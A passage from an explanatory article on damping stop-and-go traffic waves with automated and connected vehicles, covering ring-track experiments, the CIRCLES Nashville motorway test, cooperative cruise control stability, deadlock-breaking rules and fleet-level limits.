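Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated Sugiyama's experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre track. They told the drivers to close any gap that opened, so that nobody would deliberately smooth out the waves. After a wave appeared, one car switched to holding a steady speed close to the traffic's average, slowing only when safety required. The gap ahead of it grew when the car in front sped up and shrank when that car slowed, so the controlled car rarely had to brake, and the drivers behind it had a steady car to follow.

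| Control of the one car | Spread of speeds (m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Flow (cars per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with a target speed set by observers | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| A trained human driver, with a target speed set by observers | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| Software that worked out the target speed itself | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

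The first figure in each pair is for the period when the wave appeared, and the second is for the best period under control, so the comparisons favour the control. In the first experiment, the spread of speeds fell by 81 per cent and fuel use by 43 per cent. When the observers returned to the same target speed later in that experiment, the spread was 1.14 metres per second and fuel use was 16.7 litres.

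The target speed has to be quite accurate. At 7.5 metres per second the controlled car matched the traffic, but at 8 it kept catching up with the car ahead, and the wave returned. The wave also came back when the control ended. In the third experiment, the car estimated the average speed from its own speed over the previous 38 seconds, roughly one lap. This needed no outside help, but it damped the wave less well and slightly reduced the flow.

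### The Nashville motorway test

On a motorway, a car can't estimate the average speed by driving laps, and other drivers can change lanes around it. A group of universities called the CIRCLES consortium tested wave damping under these conditions on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The test ran from 14 to 18 November 2022 with a fleet of 100 cars, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* reports that a central program used live traffic data to set target speeds and sent them to the cars over the mobile network. Software in each car then overrode its ACC, using the car's own sensors.

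The most detailed published result concerns one of these cars and one wave. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, used roadside cameras to track the vehicles around a Toyota RAV4 during the morning rush hour of 16 November. The variance of speed was 19.6 among vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead of the car and 9.4 among those up to 400 metres behind, a difference of 52 per cent. The standard deviation was about 31 per cent lower behind the car, compared with a reduction of 81 per cent in the best ring experiment.

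The benefit faded with distance:

| Vehicles included behind the car | Variance compared with vehicles up to 1,400 m ahead |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,200 m | −11% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

Hayat and colleagues also looked at another lane at the same time and place, where the wave continued through the whole stretch. This makes it more likely that the car caused the improvement, but the wave in its lane might still have weakened for another reason. One wave isn't enough to estimate how large the effect usually is.

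The fading also suggests how many controlled cars a road would need. If each one calms about 600 metres of a lane that holds 40 cars per kilometre, roughly one car in 24 (about 4 per cent) has to be controlled. The planners expected only 1 to 3 per cent in Nashville, so long stretches of traffic would have had no controlled car close enough to help.

Evidence for the whole fleet is thinner. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page says the experiment smoothed traffic and lowered fuel use for all vehicles with about 5 per cent of them automated, but it doesn't give the size of either effect. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes controllers that learned by trial and error in simulation before the team deployed them in the test. A later survey of results, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans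 and colleagues, 2026), reports that controllers from Jang's team cut carbon dioxide emissions by 12 to 16 per cent in field data, and by 35 per cent when replayed against recorded traffic.

Ji and colleagues then estimated the most that wave damping could reduce emissions on the same motorway. They reconstructed more than 500,000 trips from nine weeks of camera data. For each trip they calculated a smoother one with the same start, end and travel time, which never overtook the original and never fell more than a set distance behind it. Cars would emit 10 to 14 per cent less carbon dioxide with a limit of 160 metres, depending on the lane, and 6 to 11 per cent less with a limit of 32 metres. Heavy lorries would have the largest reduction, 26 to 32 per cent with the 160-metre limit. These savings are modelled, and the calculation doesn't include other drivers' reactions to the gaps.

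Smoother traffic doesn't always save much fuel. In the simulations of *Traffic smoothing through automated vehicle control with optimal parameter selection* (2025), automated cars reduced speed oscillations in a line of ten cars by up to 47 per cent but fuel use by less than 3 per cent. Ji and colleagues note that waves in the ring experiments were about ten times as closely spaced as waves on a motorway, so those experiments probably overstate the motorway fuel saving.

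### Longer time gaps

A simpler way to weaken waves is for every car to keep further back. At 30 metres per second, a 5-metre car with a time gap of 1.2 seconds occupies 41 metres of lane, which allows 2,634 cars per hour. With a gap of 2 seconds, it occupies 65 metres, which allows 1,662 cars per hour, 37 per cent fewer.

The earlier example of an ACC system, with k₁ = 0.05 and k₂ = 0.2, shows how much stability this buys:

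| Time gap (s) | Cars per hour | Greatest growth of a ripple over ten cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2,634 | 8.2 times |
| 1.5 | 2,160 | 5.2 times |
| 2.0 | 1,662 | 2.7 times |
| 3.5 | 982 | None |

Lengthening the gap from 1.2 to 2 seconds cuts capacity by more than a third and still leaves the line unstable. The real loss may be smaller, because an unstable line is unlikely to sustain 2,634 cars per hour for long. On a road that carries only 1,500 cars per hour, the longer gap barely reduces flow. Cars could therefore keep long gaps in moderate traffic and shorten them as the road fills, but they would lose the extra stability when it matters most.

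### Radio links between cars

Radio can make short gaps stable. An ordinary ACC system notices that the car ahead is braking only after the gap or the speed difference has changed. In cooperative adaptive cruise control, the car ahead also transmits its acceleration, and the follower adds a share k₃ of it to its own:

acceleration = k₁(g − g₀ − τv) + k₂(v_leader − v) + k₃a_leader

Repeating the earlier calculation with this extra term, and with k₃ between 0 and 1, gives a new condition for string stability:

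k₁τ² + 2k₂τ + 2k₃ ≥ 2

With the same k₁ and k₂ and a time gap of 0.6 seconds, the first two terms add to 0.26. A k₃ of 0.9 adds 1.8, which is just enough. In theory, the lane could then carry about 4,700 cars per hour. Real cars take time to carry out a command, so they would need some margin. But the principle works on the road. Milanés and Shladover's line of Infinitis had amplified disturbances under ordinary ACC, but followed smoothly once the cars had a radio link.

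If the messages stop, k₃ falls to zero while the cars are still 0.6 seconds apart. Each car can then enlarge a slow ripple by up to 37 per cent. If the software treats a missing message as "no acceleration", losing even about 3 per cent of messages at random would, in this example, lower the average k₃ enough to make the line unstable. Keeping the last message until a new one arrives is better, because a single loss then causes only a short delay.

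After a longer loss of communication, the cars have to open up their gaps, which can itself cause a disturbance. At 30 metres per second, going from 0.6 to 1.5 seconds adds 27 metres to each gap. If each car does this in 30 seconds, it must travel 0.9 metres per second slower than the car ahead, so the tenth follower travels 9 metres per second (32 km/h) slower than the leader. Taking five minutes reduces the tenth follower's difference to 0.9 metres per second but leaves the cars close together and unstable for longer. If many lines of cars share a mobile network, its failure could make them all open their gaps at once and cause a traffic wave.

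### Cars that block every lane

Two cars side by side at almost the same speed need a different remedy. In the earlier example, a car that was 0.5 metres per second faster took 160 seconds to pass. If it goes another 2.5 metres per second faster while passing, it takes 27 seconds, but it exceeds its set speed by 9 km/h and perhaps the legal limit as well.

Alternatively, the software could refuse to start a pass that would take more than 30 seconds. The faster car then stays behind at 25 metres per second instead of 25.5, which adds 78 seconds to a 100-kilometre journey. This delay is small compared with the one a blocked carriageway imposes on everyone behind, but the carmaker's customers bear it while other drivers benefit.

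Radio could also help vehicles choose lanes. In *FORESEE* (2026), simulated vehicles coordinated their lane changes and sorted themselves by desired speed, with lorries mostly on the right. Cars' speeds varied less than with a standard model in which vehicles don't coordinate. Average speed was higher at most densities, and energy use was similar. On a crowded road, however, an operator may want all lanes to move at the same speed, which can reduce accidents and keep flow high.

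### Random delays and agreed priority

Identical cars can break a deadlock without exchanging messages if each waits for a random time before moving. Suppose two stopped cars each wait for a random time of up to 5 seconds, then go unless they notice that the other has started. Each car takes half a second to notice that the other is moving. In 19 per cent of attempts, the cars clash because the second starts before it notices the first. The first car to move waits 1.7 seconds on average. Delays of up to 10 seconds reduce clashes to 10 per cent of attempts but double the average wait. With four cars and delays of up to 5 seconds, clashes occur in 34 per cent of attempts.

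This works only if the delays are independent. Cars with the same software could draw the same random number if they start from the same seed, the value from which a program generates its random numbers. Random choices also make an incident harder to reproduce, unless each car records the number it drew. As with the earlier random tie-break, the cars must be able to stop safely after a failed attempt.

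An agreed priority rule avoids repeated attempts, but a fixed order can make the car at the bottom of the list wait indefinitely. One solution is to increase a car's priority the longer it waits, so that a new arrival never goes ahead of a car that has already waited. At the crossing that Safarov and colleagues simulated, this would prevent traffic from one road from taking over the junction.

It could also reduce the flow. A car that starts from rest at the edge of that crossing needs about 3.3 seconds to clear it, and the safety buffer adds 2 seconds. If cars from the two roads alternated one at a time, only about 670 per hour would cross, compared with almost 900 when one road captured the junction. Letting five cars from each road go in turn, two seconds apart, would raise the total to about 1,350. The first car in the other queue would then wait about 13 seconds instead of 5, so the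 designer has to weigh the extra flow against the longer wait.

### Behavioural contracts

A priority rule works only if every car uses the same one. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019) therefore proposes a behavioural contract for all self-driving cars. Each car is guaranteed to behave in certain ways as long as the others follow the contract. This makes the cars easier for each other to predict, and it helps investigators assign blame when something goes wrong, since they can check which car broke its guarantee.

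*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) turns the idea into a protocol for cars on a simplified road network. Each car first selects the action it prefers, and the protocol then determines whether it has precedence to take that action or must accept a less useful one. Each car must also always be able to brake safely to a stop. The paper proves that if all cars follow the protocol, they never collide in any traffic, and every car eventually reaches its destination if traffic is sparse.

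The precedence rule also prevents two cars from waiting for each other forever while both keep to the contract. If the contract specifies which car goes first, that car breaks it by waiting.

The proof of progress holds only in sparse traffic, because a car with precedence still can't move if there is no space ahead of it, as in gridlock around a city block. An operator would have to either limit the number of cars, giving up some capacity, or accept that only the proof of safety applies in heavy traffic.

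The assumption that all cars comply is harder to meet. Phan-Minh and colleagues recognise that autonomous cars will have to share the road with human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists. Even among cars, if 90 per cent follow the contract and arrive at random, all four cars at a full crossroads will be compliant only 66 per cent of the time. A compliant car can still yield to a driver who pushes in, but then the guarantee of progress no longer holds. Competing companies would also have to agree on one contract and keep following it through software updates.

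A central coordinator could enforce the rules instead. In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), a program assigns each vehicle a stretch of free road that it may not leave. The program calculates these stretches to guarantee that the vehicles avoid collisions and obey the traffic rules, but the guarantee covers only the vehicles that the program coordinates. These vehicles don't need to guess what the others will do, but they all depend on the coordinator and on their connection to it.

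### Limits on a fleet

A robotaxi operator controls many cars, so it can impose limits without waiting for its competitors. It could allow no more than three of its cars on a narrow street. Cars would have to reserve a place before entering, because two cars that check the count at the same moment might both take the last place.

Reservations can themselves cause a deadlock. Suppose streets A and B each have a limit of three cars. Three cars in A need to enter B, and three in B need to enter A. Both streets are full according to the rule, so all six cars wait, even though the road has plenty of room. The seat-reservation system described earlier has the same fault. The operator can avoid it by reserving the whole route in advance, always in the same order, or by making sure every street has an exit without a limit. The first option leaves reserved road unused, and the second may send cars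 on a detour.

The operator can also spread cars over several routes. In the earlier example, all 1,000 cars took the shortcut and every trip lasted 20 minutes. If a fleet sends its 200 cars by motorway instead, their trips still take 20 minutes, but the other 800 cars take only 16, and the average falls to 16.8. Any passenger in the fleet could save almost 4 minutes by switching to the shortcut, so the company's customers may resent being sent the slower way for other drivers' benefit. Spreading traffic can also send more cars down quiet residential streets.

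For remote assistance, a staged fallback reduces the fleet's activity before the queue grows out of control. In the invented fleet of 800 cars and 20 operators, the queue began to feed itself at about 63 waiting cars. The number of moving cars that the operator must then take off the road depends on how soon it acts:

| Cars already waiting | Moving cars to withdraw before the queue starts to shrink |
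|---|---|
| 60 | None |
| 80 | About 55 |
| 100 | About 100 |
| 150 | About 170 |
| 250 | About 210 |

The first stage, at perhaps 30 waiting cars, could be to stop accepting trips into the affected area. At 50, nearby cars could finish their trips and park. At 60, cars elsewhere could do the same, and operators could deal first with cars blocking a road. Acting early sometimes means cancelling trips over a disturbance that would have cleared by itself, but the table shows how quickly the harm from delay grows.

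The calculation assumes that withdrawn cars can park without help. If hundreds look for a space at once or return to the same depot, they may block one another. The fallback therefore needs enough designated parking places, and a car must be able to reach one without a connection. Operators such as Waymo have described similar changes, but judging how well they work would require published before-and-after comparisons.

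### Cut-ins and other side effects

A general objection is that a remedy changes how vehicles affect one another and so may create a new unwanted pattern, such as the deadlock over reservations or the wave after a lost radio link. Ji and colleagues report evidence of this from earlier field experiments on wave damping, in which other drivers cut into the large gaps and impatient drivers followed too closely behind.

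A car generally needs a large gap to absorb a whole wave by itself. If the speed of the traffic ahead swings by A either side of the average every P seconds, a car that holds the average speed needs a gap that can grow by AP/π. One of the trips that Ji and colleagues reconstructed passed through eight waves in 772 seconds, or about one every 97 seconds. At that period, a swing of 5 metres per second either way would make the gap grow by about 150 metres.

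Each cut-in uses up part of the gap that the damping car keeps in front of it. At 20 metres per second, a 5-metre car with a time gap of 1.2 seconds takes up 29 metres of lane. If one car cuts in every minute and the damping car restores its gap each time, it has to travel about half a metre per second slower than the rest of its lane. The drivers behind it either slow down too or change lanes, and lane changes can start new waves. Stern and colleagues warned of this after their experiments, which couldn't test it because the ring had only one lane.

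The Nashville car had related problems. A close cut-in could switch its controller off, and the driver had to restore a suitable gap before switching it on again. The controller also couldn't engage below 20 miles per hour (32 km/h), so in slow traffic the driver sometimes had to follow its commands by hand.

The car's radar also lost track of the car ahead several times. Hayat and colleagues recognised that this could trap the car at a low speed. If the software underestimates the speed of traffic, the car falls behind, the gap grows beyond the radar's range, and without a new reading the car keeps driving too slowly. They prevented this by making the software gradually increase its estimate of the gap until the car sped up and the radar detected the car ahead again.

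None of these problems cancelled the improvement behind the car in the analysed wave, so the objection is a reason to limit and test a remedy rather than reject it. For example, a damping car could use only 32 metres of extra gap. In Ji and colleagues' calculation, this keeps more than half of the saving available with 160 metres and leaves much less room for cut-ins.

Another proposal is for connected cars to respond to the vehicles behind them as well as those ahead. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) suggests that drivers behind such cars would be less likely to overtake, but it analyses only a single lane, so it can't confirm this. Responding in both directions could also bring back entrainment, as it did among Gershenson's simulated agents. Engineers would have to test these cars on a simulated multi-lane road where drivers can cut in and the limit on blocking every lane still applies.
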